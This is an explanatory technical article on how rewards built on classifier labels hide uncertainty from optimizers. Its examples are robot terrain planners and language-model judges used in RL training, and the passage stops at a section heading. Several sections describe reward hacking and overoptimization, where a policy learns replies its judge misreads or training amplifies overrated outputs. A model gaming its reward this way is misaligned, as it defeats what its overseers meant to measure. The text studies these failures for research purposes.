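# How rewards built on classifiers hide uncertainty from the optimizer

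## What is lost when a label stands between the input and the reward

A reward function assigns a number to an outcome so that a computer can compare outcomes and search for better ones. A cost function does the same with the sign reversed. Robots choose routes by comparing costs. Companies that build language models use rewards in training. The model writes replies, a program scores them, and a training algorithm makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. The optimizer is whatever does the searching, whether that is a planner comparing routes or a training algorithm adjusting a model. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing actions or replies.

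Many things people want to reward have no formula. No sensor measures whether ground is safe to drive on, and no simple program can check whether a reply gives sound medical advice. Engineers therefore compute the reward from the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes such as grass, gravel and water. For text, the classifier is often a judge, a second language model instructed to grade replies. Many judges use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one prompt, and mark each criterion (such as "states the maximum daily dose") as met or not met. The judge's decision on a criterion or a whole reply is called its verdict.

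Almost every classifier computes probabilities before it chooses a class. Given a photograph of some ground, it might assign 0.6 to grass and 0.4 to lava. These probabilities are its soft output. A hard label gives only the most probable class, here grass, and leaves out the probabilities. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, treats estimating the chance of rain tomorrow and deciding whether to take an umbrella as separate problems. The library's standard function makes the second kind of decision by converting a probability into a yes or no at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The documentation warns that this threshold suits few uses. In one of its examples, the best threshold for an insurer is near 0.02.

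A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on training language models with a judge, applies this to rewards. About 80% of the replies that score 0.8 should be correct, and this should remain true as the policy changes.

With x for the input and c for a class, a reward built on a hard label comes out of this chain:

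x → p(c|x) → c* = argmax p(c|x) → R(c*)

Here p(c|x) is the probability of class c given the input, argmax picks the class with the largest probability, and R lists the reward for each class. The alternative keeps all the probabilities and averages over them:

expected reward = Σ p(c|x) R(c), summed over the classes c

The reward R(c*) depends only on the classifier's top label, c*, so it is the same whether the classifier gave grass a probability of 51% or 99%. It also doesn't reflect which label came second, and that matters a great deal if the second label is lava.

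### Three worked examples

Suppose a robot has to cross a field. The direct route passes through a patch that the classifier rates 60% grass and 40% lava. Grass carries a penalty of 1, lava a penalty of 100, and the rest of the direct route a penalty of 10. A detour that avoids the patch has a total penalty of 20. Given only the hard label "grass", the planner calculates a penalty of 10 + 1 = 11 for the direct route and chooses it. But the expected penalty for the patch is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 40.6, which brings the direct route to 50.6 and makes the detour much better. The planner correctly minimised the penalty it was given, but that penalty left out the 40% chance of lava.

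*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as if a less probable class were true. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. With two classes, the best cutoff depends only on the costs. It is a / (a + b), where a is the extra cost of a false alarm and b is the extra cost of a missed danger, each compared with the right action in that situation. In the field, a is 20 − 11 = 9 for a needless detour and b is 110 − 20 = 90 for driving into lava, so the planner should take the detour whenever the chance of lava exceeds 9/99, or about 9%, whereas the hard label put the cutoff at 50%. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics department, describes a label in such cases as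 "a premature decision", because whoever sets the cutoff has already decided for someone else how much each error costs.

Moving the cutoff can correct a single choice but not a total over many patches. Suppose grass carries a penalty of 1 and lava a penalty of 100, and a route crosses ten patches, each with an independent 10% chance of being lava. The classifier labels all ten grass, so the planner computes a total penalty of 10. But the chance that at least one patch is lava is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the expected penalty is 109. Lowering the cutoff to 9% labels every patch lava and raises the total to 1,000. No cutoff gives a total close to 109, because each patch is probably grass and the danger comes from crossing ten of them.

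Small doubts add up in the same way across a rubric, and thresholding hides them. Suppose a judge scores two replies on five equally weighted criteria. It gives reply A a probability of 0.55 on every criterion, and reply B 0.95 on four and 0.45 on the fifth. A threshold at 0.5 passes A on all five, for a score of 1.0, and B on four, for 0.8. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A 0.55 and B 0.85. If the criteria are independent, A has a 5% chance of meeting all five and B has a 37% chance.

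The effect of these scores depends on the training method. A common one is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of replies to one prompt, 64 in that paper. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces the replies that end up above zero. In a group of only A and B, the thresholded scores become +1 for A and −1 for B, while the probabilities become −1 for A and +1 for B. With two replies, the division removes the size of the gap between their scores, so a wrong ranking does as much damage when the scores are close as when they are far apart. If every reply in a group gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt's rewards.

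### What the finer signal is worth

A theorem by David Blackwell shows that coarsening a signal never helps an ideal decision-maker. Blackwell compared what he called experiments, meaning sources of signals about an unknown state of the world. One signal is a garbling of another if it can be produced from the other by merging values or adding random noise, without observing the world again. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that any expected loss a decision-maker can attain with the garbled signal is also attainable with the original. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

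QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the 1951 result by noting that someone with the finer signal can always throw information away and imitate whatever someone with the garbled signal would do. The person with the garbled signal can't restore what was discarded. A hard label is a garbling of the classifier's probabilities, since argmax gives the same label for probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99.

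To get an idea of the size of the loss, suppose that half the patches labelled grass in the field are 99% grass and the other half are 60% grass, with all costs as before.

| What the planner has | What it does | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|
| The label, taken as fact | Always crosses | 31.3 |
| The label, and the knowledge that 20.5% of "grass" patches are lava | Always takes the detour | 20.0 |
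| The probability for each patch | Crosses at 1% lava, takes the detour at 40% | 16.0 |

Blackwell's theorem covers only the step from 20.0 to 16.0, because it compares decision-makers who know how reliable each signal is and weigh it accordingly. The larger step, from 31.3 to 20.0, comes from no longer assuming that the label is correct, an assumption built into any reward of the form R(c*). Someone with only the labels could therefore recover a good part of the loss by checking how often they are wrong and allowing for it.

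The theorem also depends on conditions that trained systems often violate. The probabilities must be correct, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes those that language-model judges give for their verdicts as badly overconfident. The decision-maker must use the probabilities to calculate expected loss. The relation between signal and truth must also stay fixed, and it may change if a policy is learning to write replies that its judge misreads. When these conditions don't hold, a coarser reward can even do better than a finer one, because it gives the optimizer fewer small errors to exploit.

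Sometimes the label does little or no harm. Doubt between two kinds of grass doesn't matter if both carry a penalty of 1. If the classifier is rightly almost certain, there is little uncertainty for the label to hide, at least on a short route. A one-off choice loses nothing if the threshold is set according to the penalty for each mistake, which makes it 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally bad.

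### Why search makes the errors worse

In the examples so far, nothing selected for the classifier's errors. An optimizer tends to select for errors that raise the score, because it chooses among many candidates by that score, errors included.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if estimates of value are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will tend to disappoint, because a high estimate is partly a sign of a lucky error. In their example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. For equally good options, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overestimate as the standard deviation of the error times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard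 normal distribution, where N is the number of options. That maximum is about 1.54 for ten options and 2.51 for a hundred, so the expected overestimate grows with the number of options.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that the optimizer may well be picking the best option on the available information, even though its naive estimate of that option's value is wrong. This is less reassuring for rewards built on classifiers, where an error can turn a bad reply into a full pass. Consider a judge that passes 90% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. If the policy writes good replies 20% of the time, 31% of the replies that pass are bad. On a harder prompt, where only 2% of replies are good, 84% of the passes are bad, although the judge's error rate is still 10%. Training then reinforces the replies that pass. A route planner that relies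 on terrain labels has the same problem. It favors routes through lava mislabelled as grass and avoids grass mislabelled as lava, so the route it chooses will tend to contain more than its share of the dangerous mistake.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three replies. A model writes two ordinary replies, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, 49% of the time each, and a third, with quality 0.4, 2% of the time. The reward mixes quality with a spurious feature, and the third reply scores highest because it has so much of that feature. Before training, the reward looks sound because it correlates with quality across the replies the model usually writes. Training then multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and under enough optimization pressure the model mostly writes the third reply, which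 is the worst.

Optimizing a measured reward can improve the true reward at first and harm it only later. In a toy problem from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the optimizer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. As n grows, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the optimizer increasingly picks one overrated output. Someone who stopped the experiment early would have concluded that the measured reward worked. With another measured reward, whose largest error is on an output that was already common, the true reward falls from the start.

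*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the regime in which more measured reward means strictly less true reward. Here, "reward hacking" has a broader meaning: any rise in measured reward that fails to bring about, or harms, what the reward was meant to measure. Hard labels can hide some reward hacking, because a reply's score on a criterion can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 while the reply keeps its full reward. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) studies how training can select for such changes, which do not show up in a judge's verdicts.

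### Sampled verdicts and fixed thresholds

A true/false verdict can preserve the probability behind it, depending on how the software reads the verdict from the judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the usual rubric reward as the criterion's weight w if the verdict is True and 0 otherwise, where the judge draws the verdict at random from its own probabilities. If True has a probability of 0.55, the reward is w in 55% of draws and averages 0.55w, which is exactly the soft score. Many judges instead run at temperature 0, where a language model always outputs its most probable word. *CyclicJudge* (2026) lists this as the default for judges on the benchmark MT-Bench. At temperature 0, a probability of 0.55 gives True every time, and the average reward is w.

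Sampling is noisy. With one sampled verdict per criterion, replies A and B from the rubric example are ranked correctly 78% of the time, tied 16% of the time and ranked in the wrong order 6% of the time. With the threshold, they are in the wrong order every time. Averaging repeated samples improves the sampled score, but repetition doesn't improve the thresholded score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight samples of a judge's score to estimate the expected score.

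Training itself averages over many replies, and appears to tolerate a fair amount of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested this with pass/fail rewards for code at different error rates. With 5% of good answers failed and 5% of bad ones passed, the model's average unit-test score peaked at 0.892. With both rates at 30% it peaked at 0.869, and with both at 50%, which makes the verdict a coin flip, it peaked at 0.781. The drop from raising the error rates to 30% was therefore about a fifth of the drop from raising them to 50%. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. The errors were also random, so there was no pattern in them for a policy to learn.

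Software can read the probability directly instead of sampling. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the probabilities that the judge assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" and scores the criterion as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), with no threshold. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking the mean of the judge's distribution with taking its most probable answer when judging which of two replies is better. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because the most probable answer often produced ties.

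Wang and colleagues also found that asking the judge to reason before it scores narrows its distribution over scores. When GPT-4o scored single replies on the benchmark RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning. If they are right, a probability measured after the reasoning reflects only that line, and recovering the original uncertainty requires resampling the reasoning as well as the score.

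### Ambiguity, unfamiliarity and confident error

The doubt that a hard label conceals can have different causes, and the remedies differ too.

An input is ambiguous when it fits several classes. Wet gravel at dusk may look as much like water as gravel, and competent graders may disagree on whether a reply "explains the risk clearly". Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. A well-calibrated classifier gives such inputs intermediate probabilities, which the label hides. All three worked examples involve this kind of uncertainty, and expected rewards or sampled verdicts handle it well.

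Unfamiliarity, or epistemic uncertainty, means that the input is unlike anything in the training data. In this case even the soft output may mislead, because a classifier's probabilities usually cover only the classes it has and must add up to 1. A classifier trained on grass, gravel and water must divide its probability among those three when the photograph contains lava, and it may put nearly all of it on one. Lavaland, a simulated world for testing robot planners, is built around this kind of surprise. Optimizers make unfamiliar inputs more common, since the option that looks best often lies where there is little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but the treatment it recommends lies at the edge of that data and none of the promised benefit is real. Good calibration on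 a test set is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the inputs an optimizer will find.

Errors are hardest to deal with when the classifier is confident, as when an input looks ordinary and the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.98. The expected reward is then almost the same as the reward for the hard label, and a sampled verdict will nearly always match that label. *CyclicJudge* separates a judge's random scatter from its systematic offset, the amount by which that judge consistently scores too high or too low. On two benchmarks, the offset contributed roughly a hundred times as much as the scatter. Raising the temperature adds scatter but barely changes the offset.

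Adding judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent judges would, while their random noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's scores are therefore much more consistent but almost as biased as a single judge's. Finding a confident error requires evidence from outside the judge, such as a human check on a sample of the replies that passed.

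## Robots that plan on maps of labelled terrain

The lava in the examples above comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an early account of what can go wrong when a reward depends on a classifier. *Inverse Reward Design* describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that will mostly meet grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise these terrain types and defines the reward through its output, so that the robot heads quickly for its target and avoids grass where it can. When the robot meets lava, the perception system's output is meaningless because its training data contained no lava. The reward computed from that output is therefore arbitrary, and if it happens to be high, the robot drives into the lava.

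Alice's reward was right for every terrain she considered, but it fails on lava because the classifier still has to give lava one of its labels, and every label has a reward.

### Lavaland

To test a remedy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland, a grid where a simulated robot moves one cell at a time. Each cell is grass, dirt, lava or target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the more realistic versions, Alice's reward is +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no entry for lava. The paper calls this a proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which would penalise lava. The experiments measure how often the robot enters lava.

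The remedy treats the proxy reward as evidence about what Alice wanted. A reward here is a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. If φ(ξ) adds up the features along a route ξ, the route's total reward is wᵀφ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights that capture what she wants, and M̃ the training map. The paper's model of how Alice chose her reward is then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w*ᵀφ(ξ) ] )

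E is the average over the routes that a robot following w̃ would take on the training map, and β sets Alice's assumed skill as a designer. Under this model, Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good routes on the training map. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate w* a probability proportional to P(w̃ | w*, M̃) P(w*).

The training map has no lava, so every route has a lava count of zero and the lava weight drops out of the formula. A true reward of −100 per lava cell explains Alice's choice exactly as well as one of +100. The inference therefore narrows down the weights on grass and dirt but leaves the lava weight as uncertain as before.

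The planner then has to make use of that uncertainty. Maximising the average reward over all the candidates would throw it away, because this is the same as planning with the average weights. If lava is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, its average is 0, which beats grass at −0.2. The planner instead draws a sample of candidate weights w₁, w₂, … and picks the route with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ) ]

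A stricter version takes the minimum separately for each cell along the route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it much more robust, probably because a single set of sampled weights rarely contains the worst case for every terrain. In a simple version of Lavaland, where the robot has a separate reading for each terrain type, including lava, this planner avoided lava that a planner following Alice's reward literally would cross.

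Another version imitates reward hacking. Two sensors agree everywhere on the training map, but at test time the first reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. If Alice's reward relies on the second sensor, a literal planner may head for the lava. But a reward relying on the first sensor would have produced the same routes in training, so the worst-case planner considers both rewards and chooses the target that both sensors identify.

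### Why classified terrain was harder

A real robot has no sensor that reports lava directly, so the two more realistic versions hide the terrain type and give the robot 50 noisy measurements of each cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. In one version, Alice takes 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass and fits a linear formula that converts the measurements directly into a reward. In the other, she trains a classifier to sort cells into the same three types and assigns them rewards of +1, +0.1 and −0.2.

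The results with raw measurements were much like those of the simple versions, but both the literal planner and the worst-case planner did worse with labels.

The literal planner's classifier labels each cell before the reward is applied, so a lava cell labelled "target" earns the full +1, as much as ten cells of dirt, however poorly its measurements fit that label. Even a low error rate matters because the planner searches for targets. If the classifier labelled 5% of lava cells as targets, a map with 20 lava cells would have a 64% chance of containing at least one false target.

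The worst-case planner has a different problem. It infers rewards that are linear in the 50 measurements and explain the routes on the training map, but those routes now come from a planner that uses labels, which aren't a linear function of the measurements. The inference has to find a linear reward that roughly reproduces the routes and also identify which other rewards would have done so equally well. The first task is much easier with raw measurements.

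The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because no version used the classifier's probabilities. Those probabilities might not have helped much, since the classifier had no class for lava.

A missing reward can cause the same failure even when every label is correct. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) simulated a ground vehicle in a village with grass, asphalt and mud, using the simulator's true terrain labels. A person demonstrated good driving in an area without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt. A standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations gave grass a weight of −0.304 and left mud at 0, so the planner preferred mud to grass. In one of three tests, the robot was in mud 90% of the time.

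The alternative method from Ellis and colleagues computes the probability of each of 64 candidate rewards, given the demonstrations. It then gives each terrain its average weight or, if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the lowest weight allowed. Mud now received a lower weight than grass, and the robot avoided it completely in two of the three tests. In one of those two, the route without mud was about 60% longer.

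### From an aerial photograph to a route

Outside a gridworld, the labels usually come from images. In *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation from Deep Learning-Based Perception* (Toubeh and Tokekar, 2019), a drone photographs the area that a ground robot has to cross. A neural network computes probabilities for 12 classes at every pixel and keeps the most probable class, a step known as semantic segmentation. A table converts each class into a cost, such as 1 for road, 5 for vegetation, 90 for a car and 140 for a person. A*, a standard search algorithm, then finds the route with the lowest total cost on the resulting semantic cost map.

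Toubeh and Tokekar compared the cost of each route on this map with its true cost on images that people had labelled by hand. They averaged the results over 20 images, with ten pairs of start and goal points in each. The lowest-cost routes on the correct labels had a cost of 3,200. The planner that relied on the map's labels alone chose routes with a computed cost of 1,490, less than half that figure, but their true cost was 7,925, about two and a half times as high as that of the best routes.

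The discrepancy was much larger than the network's 80% pixel accuracy on test images might suggest, because the planner searched for low-penalty pixels and found many that had low penalties only because the network had mislabelled them. In one image, the network largely missed a pedestrian.

A system from March 2026 replaces the fixed table with a language model. In Potnis, Affonso and colleagues (2026), in *CATNAV*, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash names the objects in a robot's camera image and gives each a risk r between 0 and 1, taking into account the robot's size and how it moves. In their examples, pavement gets 0.1, grass 0.3 and pedestrians 0.7. A second network computes the probability p of each class at each pixel, and the cost map follows this rule:

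k* = argmax over k of pₖ rₖ

cost = r of class k* if its probability exceeds δ, otherwise 0

Because the first line multiplies probability by risk, it can select a dangerous class that isn't the most probable. This makes the rule more cautious than an ordinary hard label, but the threshold δ can undo the caution. Suppose a pixel is 80% pavement, with a risk of 0.1, and 20% pedestrian, with a risk of 0.7. The products are 0.08 and 0.14, so the rule selects "pedestrian". The expected cost is 0.22, but with δ at 0.1 the rule assigns 0.7, as if the pedestrian were certain. With δ at 0.3 it assigns 0, which is less than the cost of definite pavement.

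Potnis and colleagues tested the system on a four-legged robot, with ten trials of each of five tasks. It reached the goal in 68% of trials, against 58% for OmniVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into movement without a cost map. On a task that required avoiding benches, it collided in three of the ten trials and OmniVLA in two. The difference is tiny, but they suggest that the cost map can underestimate the risk of narrow obstacles at a distance. Pixels whose probability falls just below δ would have that effect, though the experiments didn't test whether they were the cause.

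### Adding a penalty for doubt

The simplest repair keeps the hard label and charges extra for uncertainty. Toubeh and Tokekar set the cost of a pixel p to

C(p) = L(p) + λ V(L(p))

where L(p) is the cost of its label, V measures how much that cost varies, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their experiments used the standard deviation for V because it suited the scale of their cost table better than the variance. To estimate it, they ran the network several times on the same image with a random half of the units in its central layers switched off, a technique called dropout. They also tried bootstrapping, which trains several networks on different samples of the data. Either way, V is high where the runs disagree.

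Dropout reduced the true cost of the routes by 13%, from 7,925 to 6,911, and bootstrapping reduced it by 8%, to 7,303. The penalty steered the planner away from some of the network's errors, but the routes still cost more than twice as much as the best ones.

Sharma, Toubeh and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Aware Planning and Assignment for Ground Vehicles using Uncertain Perception*, used a similar formula, with l for the pixel's label:

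C(l) + λ Var(l)

They computed Var from the class probabilities alone, without the costs. Uncertainty between two harmless terrains therefore adds as much to the cost as equal uncertainty between road and person. With λ at 10, their planner took a short route through vegetation where the network's classification was uncertain, and with λ at 50 it went around. At high values of λ the results became erratic, because a few very uncertain pixels could dominate a route's total cost. They advise choosing λ based on both the usual variance and the range of costs.

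Both formulas can miss ambiguity. The classifier rates the patch in the first worked example 60% grass and 40% lava. If every run of the network returns those same probabilities, there is no variation to penalize, and the planner treats the patch as if it were certainly grass. Disagreement between runs is mainly a sign that an input differs from the training data, so this repair works best on such inputs.

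### Expected cost and the probability of success

Averaging the costs over the probabilities does capture ambiguity, and gives that patch a penalty of 40.6. It also needs no λ, because every term is already a cost. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-VLM*, apply the same idea to a humanoid robot that can push obstacles out of its way. Here the uncertainty is about whether a push will succeed and not about the type of terrain. If p̂ is the probability of success, the expected cost of trying is

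c(start → object) + p̂ · c(object → goal) + (1 − p̂) · c(fallback)

The fallback cost covers backing away and reaching the goal by another route. Suppose reaching a chair costs 5, continuing to the goal after moving it costs 5, and the fallback costs 25, while a detour that avoids the chair from the start costs 15. Trying to push the chair is then worthwhile if p̂ is above 0.75. A lower fallback cost would lower the cutoff, and the formula makes that adjustment without tuning.

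Yoon and colleagues compared planning by expected cost with an earlier kind of score, which adds a weighted penalty w(1 − p̂) to path length. The best value of w was 1 in a simulated garden, 20 on a construction site and 10 in a park. The two planners reached the goal equally often when w was tuned for each place. But on the construction site, the slowest tenth of successful runs averaged 32.6 seconds with the weighted score and 24.9 seconds with expected cost. The weighted score leaves out the cost of a failed push.

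They also tested what happens when the probability is wrong. They first estimated p̂ from the scores that a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked about the object. They then corrected this estimate with a statistical model fitted to about 20,000 simulated pushes by the robot. For three movable objects in a real building, the uncorrected probabilities averaged 0.33 and the corrected ones 0.90. In the chair example, the uncorrected average would give an expected cost of 23.4, which is more than the detour's 15, while the corrected average would give 12, which is less.

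The real robot accordingly tended to take detours with the uncorrected probabilities and to push objects aside with the corrected ones. The correction reduced its average distance from 16.7 metres to 10.3, and it reached the goal in all eight trials with each set of probabilities. The uncorrected probabilities were too low here, so they made the robot travel farther than necessary rather than causing an accident. The same formula would lead to failed pushes if the probabilities were too high.

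### Learning from how the ground behaves

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table of costs with measurements of traction, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. The robot first drives over varied ground and records its traction. A neural network then learns to predict a probability distribution over traction values from the terrain's label and elevation.

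The network receives hard labels without their probabilities. But because it learns from measured traction, its predictions can reflect how often the labels are wrong. If some patches labelled "grass" are mud, the predicted traction distribution for "grass" will include some low values. The earlier table has a similar step, from taking the label as fact to knowing that 20.5% of "grass" patches are lava.

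The planner uses this distribution to prepare for bad outcomes. It relies on conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. For traction Z, where low values are bad, the formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

VaR_τ is the traction value below which a fraction τ of outcomes fall. The planner simulates each candidate route as if the robot had this poor traction throughout, then picks the fastest route.

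For example, suppose vegetation gives a traction of 0.9 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%, when the robot gets stuck. The average is 0.63. With α at 0.4, the CVaR is the average of the worst 40% of cases, which are the 30% at 0 and another 10% at 0.9, so it is 0.225. A robot told to drive at 3 metres per second would cross ten metres of vegetation in 5.3 seconds at average traction and 14.8 seconds at the CVaR. It would therefore choose a ten-second detour only if it planned with the CVaR.

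CVaR also applies to costs. With α at 0.4, the patch that is 60% grass and 40% lava gets a penalty of 100, because the worst 40% of outcomes are all lava. With α at 1, CVaR equals the expected cost.

None of this helps if the robot meets ground unlike anything in its training data, because the predicted distribution itself may then be wrong. EVORA therefore has a separate measure of unfamiliarity. The traction network converts each piece of terrain into a list of numbers, z, on the way to its prediction. A second model estimates p(z), the density of training examples around that point, and rescales it:

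g(z) = (p(z) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Here p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities in the training data. If g falls below a threshold, the planner treats the terrain as unfamiliar and adds a penalty for crossing it. With a threshold of 0, the penalty applies only to terrain with a lower density than anything in the training data.

Keeping the two measures separate lets the robot respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. It can risk crossing familiar but slippery ground if that saves enough time, and still avoid unfamiliar ground with high predicted traction. Cai and colleagues report that avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the success rate in simulation and reduced how often people had to intervene with real robots.

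### Keeping every plausible label

A planner can also keep several labels for each place and prepare for the most dangerous one. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, do this for a wheeled robot that has to stay 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. Its map is a grid, and each cell holds a probability for each class. To decide which labels to keep, they use conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's scores into sets of labels with a known chance of including the right one. The scores don't need to be calibrated. The procedure has four steps:

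1. Collect environments in which the true labels are known. Sundarsingh and colleagues used 50 simulated ones.
2. Build maps of each environment along various routes. For every cell and moment, calculate 1 minus the probability that the map gave to the true label. The largest of these errors is the environment's score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With D environments and a target success rate of 1 − α, take the score at position (D + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it ŝ. For 50 environments and a target of 90%, this is the 46th score.
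4. In a new environment, keep every label whose probability in a cell is at least 1 − ŝ.

If ŝ is 0.95, for example, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 5%. The planner then treats each cell as whichever label in its set has the largest safety distance, so the robot stays 4 metres away from a cell that could be a tree or a person. If this leaves no route to the goal, the robot explores uncertain areas until more views have narrowed the sets enough to open one.

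The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new environment comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 51 positions, so the chance that it is no larger than the 46th score is at least 46/51, or about 90%. When that happens, every cell's set contains the true label, so a route that is safe for the most cautious labels is also safe in reality. Sundarsingh and colleagues approximated the largest error with ten routes per environment, and they used a stricter version of step 3 that allows for an unlucky choice of calibration environments. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors don't miss an object altogether.

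They compared three planners in 61 simulated environments. One used only the most probable label. Another trusted the map's raw probabilities, adding labels in order of probability until they summed to the target. The third used the conformal sets. With a target of 90%, the results were as follows:

| Planner | Runs in which every set held the true label | Tasks completed safely | Average route |
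|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 10% | 66% | 48.9 m |
| Raw probabilities | 42% | 77% | 66.1 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 97% | 71.7 m |

The planner that used the most probable label had at least one wrong label on its map in 90% of runs but failed in only 34%, because a wrong label matters only if it affects the route.

Most failures of the first two planners involved partly hidden objects. In one case a person stood among trees, and the most probable label for that cell was "tree". The first planner kept only the distance required for a tree, and by the time it detected the person, the robot was already too close. The set based on raw probabilities also contained only "tree", so the map must have given "tree" at least the full target probability. The conformal set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot stayed farther away. The label in this test determined only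 how far away to stay, whereas in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, it also affected where the software expected a pedestrian to go.

The classifier was confidently wrong about the person among the trees, so its raw soft output would have been little better than the hard label. Conformal prediction could allow for this error because the calibration environments contained similar ones. In the simulator, people tended to stand near trees in both the calibration and test environments.

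However, the table makes the raw probabilities look worse calibrated than they were. The planner that used them had a 90% target for each cell, while the conformal planner had a 90% target for all cells at once. If many cells each had a 10% chance of error, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would miss a true label somewhere. Part of the gap between 42% and 90% therefore comes from small chances of error adding up across the map. With the target raised to 95%, the raw-probability planner completed 93% of tasks and the conformal planner 98%. The stricter target recovered much of the difference, but the raw probabilities gave no way to tell in advance how strict it had to be.

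The conformal guarantee weakens when the new environments differ from the calibration ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues varied the number and position of the trees and changed the light from midday to dawn or dusk. The share of runs in which every prediction set contained the true label fell from 90% to 80%, below the target, and safe completion fell from 97% to 93%. Changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light.

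### What caution costs

With a target of 90%, the conformal planner's routes were 47% longer than those of the planner using the most probable label, and exploration made up about 19% of the distance. Much of the extra length came from considering more than one label, since routes based on raw probabilities were already 35% longer. Using conformal sets instead of raw probabilities added 5.6 metres and raised safe completion by 20 percentage points.

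A cautious robot may also fail to finish its task. If exploration doesn't narrow the sets, every route may pass too close to something that could be a person. Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest lowering the target in such cases to the highest success rate at which some route exists. The robot can then move again, but with a weaker guarantee.

Cai and colleagues found a similar limit with CVaR. In simulations where vegetation covered 70% of the central area and could trap the robot, a planner with a large fixed penalty on vegetation had the best success rate because it always went around the vegetation. The CVaR planners could reach the goal faster, but less reliably. Lowering α to make them more cautious helped only up to a point, after which they reached the goal less often. The traction-based planner then assumed such low traction that it predicted almost no movement within its planning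 horizon, and it could get stuck because no route seemed to make progress.

Planning for the worst case, as in Lavaland, also rules out good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they propose that it should ask its designer about such things. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) develops a version that does this. As the robot encounters new environments, a person compares a few candidate rewards and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in each. The answers narrow the range of plausible rewards for terrain missing from the original training map, so the worst-case planner no longer has to avoid it just because it is new.

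## Two road accidents in which software acted on a class label

Unlike terrain, other road users move, so a self-driving car has to predict where they will go. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the label on a pedestrian determined which movements the software considered. In San Francisco in October 2023, a label on the collision itself determined what a driverless car did next. A planner on a semantic cost map ends up favouring mislabelled pixels, but the errors in these two accidents arose by chance and not through the planner's search, so they are not examples of the optimizer's curse.

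### How a label became a predicted path

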